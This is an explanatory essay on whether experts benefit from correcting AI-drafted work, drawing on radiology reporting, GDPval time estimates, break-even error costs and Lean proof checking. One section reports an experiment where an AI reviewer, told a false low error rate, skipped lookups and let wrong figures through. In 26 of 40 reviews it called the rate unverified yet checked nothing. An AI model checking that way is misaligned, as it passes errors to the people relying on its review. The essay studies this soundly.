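# Whether Experts Benefit from AI Analysis They Must Correct

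## What it means for an expert to correct a model's analysis

AI models now write first versions of work that only trained professionals used to produce, such as diagnoses, legal memos, code changes and research syntheses. Each of these first versions is a *model analysis*, or *draft* for short. An expert normally has to check the draft and correct any errors before anyone can rely on it. The expert could have spent that time doing the work unaided, so the draft may not leave them better off, and whether it does can depend on the kind of work.

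Radiology is a good first case because the work has a definite product. A radiologist studies an X-ray or a scan and writes a report that other doctors use to treat the patient. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes how a 12-hospital American health system put a drafting model into daily use in late 2023. When a new X-ray comes in, a server collects the image, an earlier image for comparison and a few facts such as the reason for the examination, and the model turns these into report text within seconds. The radiologist, who would otherwise dictate the report, can open a template containing the draft, check it against the images, edit it and sign. Huang and colleagues compare this to a senior radiologist reviewing a trainee's report.

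Companies are now trying to bring the same arrangement to market. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its breakthrough designation to software that drafts chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings. The designation speeds up a device's review but does not permit its sale. A company press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), announces the same status for a system that uses the patient's earlier images, clinical history and previous reports as well as the current image.

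### From draft to signature

In an invented example, a 66-year-old woman has had a cough for two months. Her draft X-ray report reads: "There is a shadow in the lower right lung, new since the previous X-ray and probably pneumonia. The heart is of normal size. There is an old, healed fracture of the left sixth rib. Her doctor should treat the infection and repeat the X-ray in six weeks."

The radiologist has to check whether the model's draft report is true, partly by comparing each sentence with the matching part of the film. The draft can also leave out findings, and *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* cites both omissions and factual inaccuracies as reasons radiologists must still review generated reports carefully. Because no sentence in the draft mentions a nodule that the model overlooked, the radiologist has to search the whole film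 to find it, which is much of the work of reading the film without a draft.

The time and effort that all this takes is the *checking burden*. It applies to every draft, even a perfect one. If the radiologist needs two minutes to confirm that all four sentences are right and nothing is missing, the burden is two minutes. The way a system presents its draft can raise or lower it. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026), a design proposal, recommends showing the source of drafted text, such as a measurement or an earlier report, and flagging any claim without support. By contrast, a training exercise in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes a hypothetical group of European hospitals where, for X-rays that the system classes as normal, the screen shows only the draft and a confidence score, with no part of the image highlighted to suggest where the radiologist should look.

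Suppose the radiologist checks the woman's report and finds two errors. The first is that the report places the healed fracture in the sixth rib, when it is in the seventh. The radiologist fixes this by changing one word. This is a *local error*, a mistake that the expert can correct without changing the rest of the analysis.

The other fault is that the model called the shadow "new" because it compared today's film with one from two years ago, when the lung was clear. It did not use a film from eight weeks ago, taken before the patient had a course of antibiotics, which shows the same shadow at the same size. A shadow that has not changed after treatment fits pneumonia poorly and raises the suspicion of cancer. So neither the diagnosis nor the advice holds, and the patient needs a CT scan soon, not another six weeks of waiting. Changing "new" to "unchanged" would make the report contradict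 itself. The radiologist has to redo the comparison with the right film and rewrite nearly everything that matters. This is a *fundamental error*, a mistake in a premise, method or framing that invalidates what rests on it, so that much of the work needs redoing.

*Repair effort* is the time and work needed to make a faulty draft usable once the expert knows what is wrong with it. Here, fixing the rib takes a couple of seconds and fixing the comparison takes several minutes. Repair often goes beyond errors of fact. In *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (2026), a radiologist who edited AI-written reports corrected the facts, refined the phrasing, and added clinically relevant details. Refining phrasing and adding details take time even when every statement in the draft is true.

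The harm an error could do is separate from the work of correcting it, so a local error can be dangerous and a fundamental one harmless. A draft that puts a collapsed lung on the left instead of the right may need only one changed word, yet a doctor who acted on it could put a drain into the wrong side of the chest. When Huang and colleagues asked radiologists to grade finished reports, they classified findings by potential harm, counting a finding as critical if reporting it incorrectly would change the patient's immediate care.

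The radiologist signs the report last, taking responsibility for every sentence, regardless of who or what wrote it. A *missed error* is an error in the draft that the expert accepts as correct. For example, if the radiologist signs the report with the word "new" still in it, the error is missed and the woman waits the six weeks.

One possible cause is *deference*, or automation bias, which means accepting a model's answer because the model gave it. Hall (2026), covering Aidoc's software for the trade press, reports that the company itself acknowledges the problem. A radiologist who sees "new since the previous film" and doesn't open the old films because the model has already compared them has deferred, while one who opens them and misjudges the shadow has made an ordinary misreading. Both sign the same wrong report, so it takes an experiment to tell the two errors apart.

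### A draft, a second opinion or a critique

Correcting a draft is only one way for an expert to use a model. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions, defines AI-first assistance as any arrangement in which the problem and the model's answer appear together and the person decides what to do with the answer. Correcting a draft fits this definition, so the expert may never form a view independent of the model's answer.

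With a second opinion, the expert instead commits to a preliminary answer before seeing the model's, then reconsiders (the review's term is AI-follow assistance). In the X-ray case, the radiologist would write "unchanged shadow, suspicious" and only then see "new shadow, probably pneumonia" on the screen. The disagreement is useful because it prompts the radiologist to check which earlier film each reading relied on. A second opinion can catch something the radiologist got wrong, but it can hardly save time, because the radiologist has already done the whole job.

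A critique also starts from the expert's work, but the system comments on that work and need not offer a complete answer of its own. Miller (1983), in *ATTENDING*, presented a program that reviewed a physician's plan for anaesthesia before an operation, and contrasted it with systems that in effect try to tell physicians what to do. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, described the general pattern, in which the user proposes a decision and the system evaluates it, points out risks and suggests improvements or alternatives. A report from DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, notes that such programs can work with limited knowledge. This makes them suitable for open-ended fields, where nobody could build in everything relevant, and for users who want to keep the decision themselves. More recently, *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring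 and Quality Assurance* (2026) evaluates software that checks reports radiologists have already dictated and flags problems.

When the system comments on a report the expert has already written, the expert has to check only the comments. The expert can dismiss an obviously wrong comment in seconds, and a problem the system misses leaves the report no worse than it was. The risk is that the expert will accept a plausible but wrong comment and change a correct answer.

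"Evaluative AI" is closely related to the critique. The system gives evidence for and against the hypotheses the person is considering, but does not recommend any of them. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compares this approach with the AI-first and human-first arrangements.

One product can combine these forms. The imaginary hospitals in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* use a single system to draft reports on X-rays it classes as normal with high confidence, support diagnosis on abnormal ones, and compare each signed report with its own reading, flagging large discrepancies. The last function is a second opinion delivered as a critique. The system might do some of these jobs well and others badly, so a single overall assessment of whether it helps the radiologists would obscure those differences.

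### The question before language models

Experts were correcting computer output long before language models. Translators have long corrected the output of translation software, a job called post-editing, and have had to ask whether this is better than translating from the original. In medicine, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis in Medical Imaging* (Doi, 2007) traces computer reading of scans back to the 1960s, when researchers generally assumed that computers could replace radiologists in detecting abnormalities. Those attempts failed, partly because computers weren't powerful enough and digital images were hard to get. In the 1980s, researchers began developing programs whose output radiologists would consider before making the final decision themselves. *Expanding Horizons* describes the first such program that the FDA approved for screening mammograms, the 1998 ImageChecker, which used one algorithm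 to look for calcifications (tiny bright spots) and another to look for masses. *The Current State of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging and Nuclear Medicine* explains that the FDA required radiologists to interpret the images themselves before seeing the computer's marks. Computer-aided reading therefore entered clinics as a second opinion, whereas an expert using a drafting tool sees the model's answer first.

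### What counts as better off

An expert who uses a model might finish sooner, produce better reports with fewer errors, or find the work less tiring. People call each of these a benefit, but a gain in one can come with a loss in another.

In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's Center for AI in Medicine and Imaging, says software that marks possible abnormalities can slow radiologists down because they have to check every mark and decide which are false. A radiologist who does so may catch a cancer that would otherwise have been missed, even though the work takes longer. Signing every draft report after a glance would cut reporting time to almost nothing, but every error in the drafts would reach patients.

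Effort can also change independently of time, so timing the work would not measure it. Editing a draft might take a radiologist as long as dictating a report but leave them less tired at the end of the day, because they no longer have to dictate. Editing might also be faster but more tiring, because finding one wrong word in a fluent paragraph requires constant suspicion.

For these reasons, a single measure is not enough. Huang and colleagues logged how long radiologists took to document each X-ray, and had other radiologists grade the finished reports without knowing which had begun as AI drafts. The graders scored clinical accuracy and text quality on separate scales, and the lowest grade for text quality was "Rewrite needed". Huang and colleagues left the effect on burnout to longer studies.

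A *usefulness rating* is an expert's score, usually on a short numbered scale, of how much an analysis helped or would help in practice. For example, a radiologist might sign the report and give the draft 4 out of 5. The 4 could mean that the draft saved the radiologist dictation, or that it drew attention to a nodule. An error that the radiologist missed cannot lower the score, because the radiologist does not know about it.

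For a given benefit, there is usually a *break-even point*, which is the model reliability, or the harm from a missed error, at which using the model is worth as much as not using it. If time is the only benefit that matters, a radiologist who saves one minute on each sound draft and loses four on each faulty one breaks even when four in five drafts are sound.

### The expert alone and the model alone

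"Better off" also needs a baseline. This can be either the expert alone, meaning the same radiologist with the usual tools and no draft, or the model alone, meaning the uncorrected draft.

The expert's corrected reports need to be compared with both the expert's unaided work and the model's uncorrected drafts. Suppose a radiologist working alone reports 90 of 100 films correctly, the model's drafts are right on 95, and the radiologist gets 93 right by correcting those drafts. The radiologist did better with the drafts than without them, but the corrections made the reports slightly worse, because they turned more right drafts into wrong ones than wrong drafts into right ones. Now suppose the radiologist alone gets 95 right and the model 90, while the corrected total is still 93. Counting only the errors fixed would make the corrections look like a success, and they did improve the drafts,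 but the radiologist would have done better working alone.

*Complementarity* means that an expert and a model together do better than either does alone, which in both versions of the example means more than 95. Schleiger, Mason and colleagues, in *Collaborative Intelligence*, made this a condition for counting something as collaboration between people and AI. The standard is demanding, and a hospital that cares only whether its radiologists do better than before could reasonably settle for less. It would then want to know why it was not using the model's reports uncorrected. The law or caution may rule that out, but comparing the combined result with the model's alone would still show what the expert's checking adds.

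The model does not have to be as good as the expert for complementarity to occur. Doi argues that a program with many false alarms can still help if it finds some subtle lesions that physicians have trouble seeing and its false alarms are obvious enough to dismiss at once. The benefit depends on the program and the physician making different errors, and on the physician recognizing the program's errors. Doi concludes that a score for the program alone cannot show whether it helps, because a computer-aided system, unlike an automated one, performs only as well as the physician who uses it.

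## When correcting takes less time than starting afresh

If only time counts, whether correcting AI drafts is worthwhile depends on how long they take to check and repair, and on how often they are good enough to keep.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of the same name, which contains professional tasks from 44 occupations. Each task comes from real work and ends in a product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. Experts in the occupation compared unlabelled versions by a model and a human professional and picked the better one. An appendix uses the results to estimate how long the work would take an expert who started from the model's version.

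### One attempt

The estimate needs four quantities:

- $H$ is the time a human expert needs unaided, on average 404 minutes for the 220 tasks that OpenAI published.
- $M$ is the time the model needs to produce a draft, about four and a half minutes for GPT-5.
- $R$ is the time an expert needs to review a draft, on average 109 minutes.
- $w$ is the share of drafts the expert can accept. Patwardhan and colleagues use the share that graders rated better than the human version.

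Suppose the expert asks for one draft, reviews it, keeps it if it is good enough and otherwise does the whole task by hand. Every task then costs $M + R$, and a fraction $1 - w$ of tasks costs $H$ as well:

$$T_1 = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

The attempt pays when $T_1$ is less than $H$. Taking $H$ from both sides leaves $M + R < wH$, or

$$w > \frac{M + R}{H}$$

So the draft saves time on average only if the chance that it spares the expert the job is greater than the fraction of the job's time spent getting and reviewing it. For a seven-hour task, ignoring $M$, the threshold is 109/420, or about 26%. With the 404-minute average and GPT-5's drafting time, it is 28%. The threshold varies considerably with $H$. Another table in the same paper gives an average of 9.49 hours for the published tasks, which would lower the threshold to about 20%.

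Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the effect of four models on experts' speed, and found that some save time while others slow experts down. The last three columns give speed relative to an unaided expert, so a value below 1 means the work takes longer with the model.

| Model | Drafts rated better than the expert's | Drafting alone, no review | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
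| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 drafts 90 times as fast as an expert works, but when the expert has to review the draft and redo the work if needed, the expert finishes only 1.12 times as fast, in about 360 minutes instead of 404. GPT-4o would have slowed experts down. The savings in money are slightly larger, because reviewing cost $86 of expert time on average and doing the task cost $361. GPT-5 makes the work 1.18 times cheaper with one attempt and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated attempts.

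### Trying again

An expert who rejects the first draft might ask for another, up to $n$ times, before doing the task by hand. The paper's formula for this is

$$T_n = (M + R)\,\frac{1 - (1 - w)^n}{w} + (1 - w)^n H$$

The fraction in the first term is the average number of drafts the expert reviews, and $(1 - w)^n$ is the chance that all $n$ drafts fail. An expert who never gives up spends $(M + R)/w$ on average. For GPT-5 that is 291 minutes, which gives the 1.39 in the table.

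The formula is a weighted average of $(M + R)/w$ and $H$, so $T_n$ is less than $H$ at exactly the same threshold as for a single attempt. More attempts increase the loss for a model below that threshold, which is why GPT-4o drops from 0.87 to 0.46.

All this assumes that each new draft has the same chance of success as the last. Patwardhan and colleagues think this understates how much the models help, since the expert would improve the prompt and get quicker at reviewing. But the 1.39 figure is also biased in the models' favor, because it applies the average 39% success rate to every task, while failed drafts come disproportionately from tasks the model is bad at. On a task where GPT-5 succeeds one time in twenty, an expert who kept asking for new drafts until one succeeded would spend more than 2,000 minutes, so a sensible expert would stop after a draft or two.

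### What the formula assumes

This calculation assumes that the expert never accepts a bad draft. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields could outweigh any saving.

The two main times were also measured differently. Experts reported $H$ themselves, and other experts in the occupation checked their figures, while software logged $R$ as graders worked. If the experts had overestimated $H$ by a quarter, the true average would be 323 minutes and the threshold 35%, leaving GPT-5 only just above it. $R$ could be too long or too short, because a grader deciding which of two products is better isn't doing quite the same job as a professional who will have to sign one of them.

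The assumption that an expert must redo a failed draft from the beginning looks too pessimistic. In the conference version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' complaints and found that GPT-5 left out required content in 5.4% of all its samples, broke the formatting in 5.1%, and made factual errors in 2.2%. An expert can often add a missing section or fix a slide layout without changing the rest.

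Using wins for $w$ is probably the assumption that matters most, because a draft can lose a comparison and still be usable. When other experts reviewed the losing GPT-5 drafts, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of their ratings were bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that were catastrophic. If the expert redid only the bad or catastrophic drafts, at most about 18% of the total, one attempt would take around 185 minutes, and the speedup would be 2.2 instead of 1.12.

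An AI draft can also be better than the human version and still be unfit for use, if both are weak. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) avoids the comparison by asking workers with experience of the job to score short text outputs from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would receive them. Scores of 1 to 3 mean substantial or complete rework, 4 to 6 mean useful after edits, and 7 or more means usable as delivered. Across 41 models, 60% of outputs scored at least 7, ranging from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. This share is closer to the formula's $w$. The formula does not cover drafts in the middle band, which the expert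 neither accepts as delivered nor throws away.

### Better drafts, same review

Models have improved since GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives GDPval scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5. (OpenAI gave no score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).) These newer scores count ties as well as wins, so they aren't strictly comparable with the table. With $w$ at 84.9% and $R$ still at 109 minutes, one attempt takes about 170 minutes, a speedup of 2.4. Review takes 109 of those minutes and would take just as long if the model answered instantly and never failed, so the speedup could not exceed 3.7.

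Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that the speedup from one attempt with GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 3.56. The range is wide because fixing a failed draft might take anywhere from no time to as long as redoing the task, and experts might accept more drafts than the 39% that win. GDPval's published data are not enough to narrow it. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark said models were roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out review.

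In *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), experts who did the GDPval tasks with AI took about 23% less time on average than those who did them without it, a speedup of 1.3. The recorded time includes prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting, and some tasks took longer with AI. Different people worked in the two conditions, so differences between them may explain part of the difference in time. Still, 1.3 is much closer to the bottom of Lijo's range than the top, even though these experts used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which are much newer than GPT-5.

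GDPval mostly leaves out the time it takes to explain a task, because its prompts supply the full context, which an expert at work would first have to write down. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse. So the expert either spends the time explaining or accepts a lower $w$. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues more generally that this work remains even if checking is automatic and perfect, because it treats knowing whether an answer is right as separate from knowing what the right answer would be. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* uses the same gap between tidy benchmark tasks and messy work to explain why models could match experts on GDPval while their economic effects stayed limited.

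### Adding repair and missed errors

Two changes make the calculation more realistic. The first is to let the repair time differ from $H$. If an accepted draft still needs $a$ minutes of trimming, and a faulty one takes $F$ minutes on average to put right, then

$$T = M + R + wa + (1 - w)F$$

Setting $a = 0$ and $F = H$ gives the GDPval formula. When $M + R + F$ is less than $H$, drafts save time even if every one is faulty. $F$ can exceed $H$, for instance when an expert spends an hour trying to fix a draft before giving up on it.

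The second change is to let the expert miss things, and here the arithmetic starts to mislead. Take an invented case. An expert working alone needs 240 minutes for a report and makes no errors. Checking a draft takes 60 minutes, trimming an accepted one takes 10, and 70% of drafts are sound. Drafting time is negligible. If the expert catches every bad draft and redoes it, the average report takes

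$$60 + 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 240 = 139 \text{ minutes}$$

Now suppose the expert spends the same 60 minutes checking but misses half the bad drafts. The expert accepts and trims 85% of drafts and redoes 15%:

$$60 + 0.85 \times 10 + 0.15 \times 240 = 104.5 \text{ minutes}$$

The average has fallen by 34.5 minutes only because the expert no longer redoes reports that needed redoing, and 15% of the reports are now wrong. Compared with working alone, the expert saves 135.5 minutes per report but adds an average of 0.15 wrong reports. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong report does less harm than losing 135.5/0.15, or about 903 minutes (15 hours), of somebody's time. A bad legal filing or a wrong diagnosis could easily do more harm than that.

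An expert who misses half the errors is still better off than with no model if a wrong report wastes less than 903 minutes. But missing half saves only 34.5 minutes compared with catching everything, and it leaves the same 15% of reports wrong, so it is worth it only if a wrong report wastes less than 230 minutes. Between 230 and 903 minutes, the expert benefits from the model but would benefit more by checking properly.

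The table adds two more experts. One skims each draft for five minutes and accepts everything. The other catches every bad draft, corrects half of them in 30 minutes each, and redoes the rest from scratch.

| How the expert uses the draft | Average minutes | Wrong reports | Beats working alone if a wrong report costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches and redoes every bad draft | 139 | 0% | any amount |
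| Catches every bad draft, mends half of them in 30 minutes | 107.5 | 0% | any amount |
| Misses half the bad drafts | 104.5 | 15% | under 903 minutes |
| Skims and accepts everything | 15 | 30% | under 750 minutes |

The experts in the second and third rows differ by only three minutes on average, so a manager who only timed them could hardly tell that one is good at repair and the other is passing bad work. Judged by time alone, more careless checking appears to save more time, and the expert who skims looks best of all.

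*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) has a formula for the worker's total effort with the same property. The worker chooses how carefully to check, catches more errors by checking more carefully, and redoes the task only after finding an error. Missing an error therefore saves the worker effort but harms whoever relies on the result. The model also predicts that when the options are almost equally attractive, a small change in the worker's or the AI's skill can switch the worker from working alone to delegating, with or without checks.

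### The break-even cost of an error

Lijo calls the 903 minutes above the *break-even defect cost*. The title of Lijo's paper refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who tried shaving with two razors at once. He saved 44 seconds but lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

The method needs only two measurements, both made on finished work: the average time saved per task, and the difference in the share of results that contain an error with and without the model. Independent auditors count the errors without knowing which results used the model. Dividing the time saved by the difference in error rate gives the break-even time per error. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall when an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. If a tool makes work slower but reduces errors, the test reverses, and the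 tool is worth using when an error takes longer than the break-even time. A tool that both saves time and reduces errors doesn't need this calculation. Health economists compare treatments in the same way, using money instead of minutes and health outcomes instead of errors.

The advantage is that readers don't have to agree on how much an error matters. Each reader can choose how much weight to give it, which will be very different for a wrong figure in a board paper than for a wrong colour on a slide.

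Lijo applies it to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants GPT-4. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so we can learn little about current tools from the numbers, but few experiments have reported both time and error rates in a form that allows the division. Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose one task in advance because GPT-4 did it badly, even though it resembled ordinary consulting work.

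| Group | Correct | Average minutes | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without GPT-4 | 84.5% | 37.7 | |
| GPT-4 only | 70.6% | 30.9 | about 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 | about 47 minutes |

The consultants who had the overview of prompting saved 11.5 minutes but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives about 47, so GPT-4 saved time overall on this task only if someone could find and correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes, not much longer than the whole task took by hand. Lijo doubts many clients would accept that, which seems right. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants were 25% faster and their work scored higher, so there was no loss of quality to weigh against the time saved.

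Lijo points out that we can't conclude from the data that the consultants trusted GPT-4 too much. A consultant in an experiment has little to lose from a wrong answer, and might rationally choose not to check.

### Which average, and of what

Lijo has several other objections to how people report time saved, and the choice of average is the one most likely to mislead readers. Suppose a 10-minute task takes 15 minutes with a model and a 200-minute task takes 150. Averaging the two ratios gives a 12.5% increase in time, while comparing the total times gives a 21% decrease. Lijo prefers the total because that is what a manager means by hours saved. When the research group METR timed 246 programming tasks, the measured slowdown from AI was either 19% or 24%, depending on the average used.

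A second common figure is the share of tasks on which AI helped. Most experiments cannot measure it because each person does each task only once, either with the model or without. METR's times are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

Testing which tasks a model handles reliably can overstate its success rate if the same drafts are used to choose the tasks and measure the rate. Suppose a model is right exactly 80% of the time on each of 200 tasks, and a task counts as reliable if at least nine of ten test drafts pass. About 38% of the tasks would qualify by luck alone, and their success rate on those drafts would appear to be 93%. On fresh drafts, it would average 80%.

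Lijo also retracts part of an earlier proposal for a benchmark, which added the time for redoing failed drafts to measured completion times that already included it. Anyone combining a formula like GDPval's with timings from real work could make the same mistake.

### How much checking is worth doing

So far the checking time has been fixed, but an expert can choose it. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of not yet having found an error decays exponentially with time. Let $k$ be the average time needed to find an error that is there, $r$ the time to repair it and $c$ the later cost of missing it. Checking is then worthwhile only if the share of faulty drafts is above

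$$\frac{k}{c - r}$$

If an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if missed, checking is worthwhile only when the model's error rate is above about 0.85%. Above that threshold, an expert who checks the ideal amount lets errors through at the same 0.85% rate. A better model therefore shortens the checking but doesn't reduce the errors that remain until its own error rate falls below the threshold. A smaller $k$, meaning work that is easier to check, does reduce them, and fields differ widely in $k$. The rate stays constant at 0.85% only under the assumption of exponential search.

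A more robust result is that an expert who overrates the AI checks less, finishes sooner and misses more errors. Under the exponential model, an expert who thinks drafts are faulty a tenth as often as they are finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted. This assumes the expert still does some checking. An expert who underrates the AI by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes.

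Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer received short briefs with nine financial figures for three companies and could look up the companies' filings one line at a time. Some briefs contained one planted error. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so looking up all nine lines saved time on average if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

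When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it mostly followed that arithmetic, usually checking nothing at 2% and checking everything from 10% upward. Lijo then told it that 3% of drafts were faulty when the real figure was 30%. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it had the true rate. The reduced checking saved about 21 minutes per draft but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. It would have broken even if each missed error took up about 95 minutes, far less than the 600 in the instructions.

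The reviewer missed errors only because it hadn't looked up a line that exposed them. Whenever it did, it corrected the figure. Warning it to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the figure unverified but checked nothing.

The experiment tested one model with the costs written into its instructions, so it isn't direct evidence about people, whose catch rates have been measured separately. In one case, checking was a waste. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs with no errors of its own. In 20 test cases, having Sonnet review Haiku's draft took 3.2 times as long and cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and neither method let an error through. A run of 140 clean drafts puts the error rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence, under the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile, so the review could have been skipped.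 With the 0.85% threshold from the earlier example, justifying that decision would have required checking 352 drafts in a row and finding no errors.

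## How hard the analysis is to check

Lijo's $k$, the time needed to find an error, can be a few seconds for a programmer who runs a test on a new function, while a climate assessment has no quick check. It matters most whether the expert can use something outside their own judgment, such as a test or a source, to determine whether the draft is right.

Many drafts are easy to check in some respects and hard in others. When a legal memo cites a case, a lawyer can confirm in a minute that the case exists. But the lawyer has to read the judgment to find out whether it supports the argument, and redo some of the research to find out whether the memo has overlooked a better case. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that because lawyers owe duties of honesty to the court, any efficiency they gain from AI brings a matching need to verify its output by hand, so AI's net value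 to them is often negligible. This is plausible where reading the authorities is most of the job, but less so where the lawyer already knows the material, as when a model summarizes a contract that the lawyer negotiated.

### Whether the expert did the underlying work

Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked three Norwegian news organizations what their human checks cost. At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily, reporters write their own stories and a model then writes a short version of each. The reporter checks the short version, and an editor checks it again. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, gave these estimates:

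| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Reporter writes the short version by hand | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Reporter checks the model's version | a few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Editor checks it | 1 to 2 minutes |

Vold guesses that one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it misses the main point. At their longest, the two checks take about four minutes in total, which saves no time, although an editor would presumably also check a version written by a person. Nobody timed the work. Trattner discloses funding ties to the organizations.

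Trattner's explanation is that checking takes little effort for whoever did the work. In offices, the person checking often didn't do the work and must first find out what a right answer would look like. Trattner cites a survey in which employees lost nearly 40% of the time AI saved them to rework, though the survey covered longer documents. The task may matter as much as who checks it, because shortening a finished story gives a model few chances to invent anything. Trattner says the two explanations can't be separated here.

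The newsroom's quick check also depends on the reporter having researched and written the story, so the model can save only the last few minutes of the job. An expert who gives a model the whole analysis saves more work but doesn't gain the knowledge that would make checking quick. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes the extreme case, a user who has no idea what a sound answer looks like and so can't judge the output or recognize that it has failed.

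### Length, and knowing when to stop

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes a "verification burden" in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), a Kansas Press Association reprint of an article written for The Conversation. People checking work don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like, so they have no obvious point at which to stop, whereas people making something usually know when it is finished or good enough. An expert who finds an error has to correct it and check again, while one who finds nothing has no visible progress to show for the time. Feigh cautions that the existing studies don't establish a universal verification "tax".

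Some checks have a clear end. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment could stop once it had looked up all nine figures in a brief. The time needed to check figures against sources grows roughly in proportion to their number. Checking whether the figures are consistent with each other can take much longer, since 20 figures form 190 pairs and 40 figures form 780. An expert looking for something the draft left out can't use a list of the draft's contents to decide when to stop.

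### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians can now check proofs almost automatically. In the programming language Lean, a person or a model can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to verify every step, and the proof won't compile if a step doesn't follow.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. A mathematician can easily spend longer reading one paper. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

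About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. A wrong sign that broke a step would have stopped a Lean proof from compiling. The post also describes what a person must still do when code is available.

The main job is to check that the theorem in the code is the intended one. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. The version in the code is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. Failed attempts to prove the theorem would expose this mistake, but they would not expose one that makes a theorem easier to prove. If a definition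 describes an object that cannot exist, every claim about that object is trivially true, and Lean will accept the proof.

An expert can usually spot such a mistake in two lines of code. But for some theorems the statement itself is enormous, because Lean's trusted library, Mathlib, doesn't yet contain the necessary definitions:

- A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem when the post appeared, relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.
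- The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the "sporadic" groups, and thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

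The code may also prove less than the paper. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader told only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume the code proves the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted one counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. One is enough to disprove it, but OpenAI's six papers also state that there are infinitely many, and a reader can't rely on the Lean check for that.

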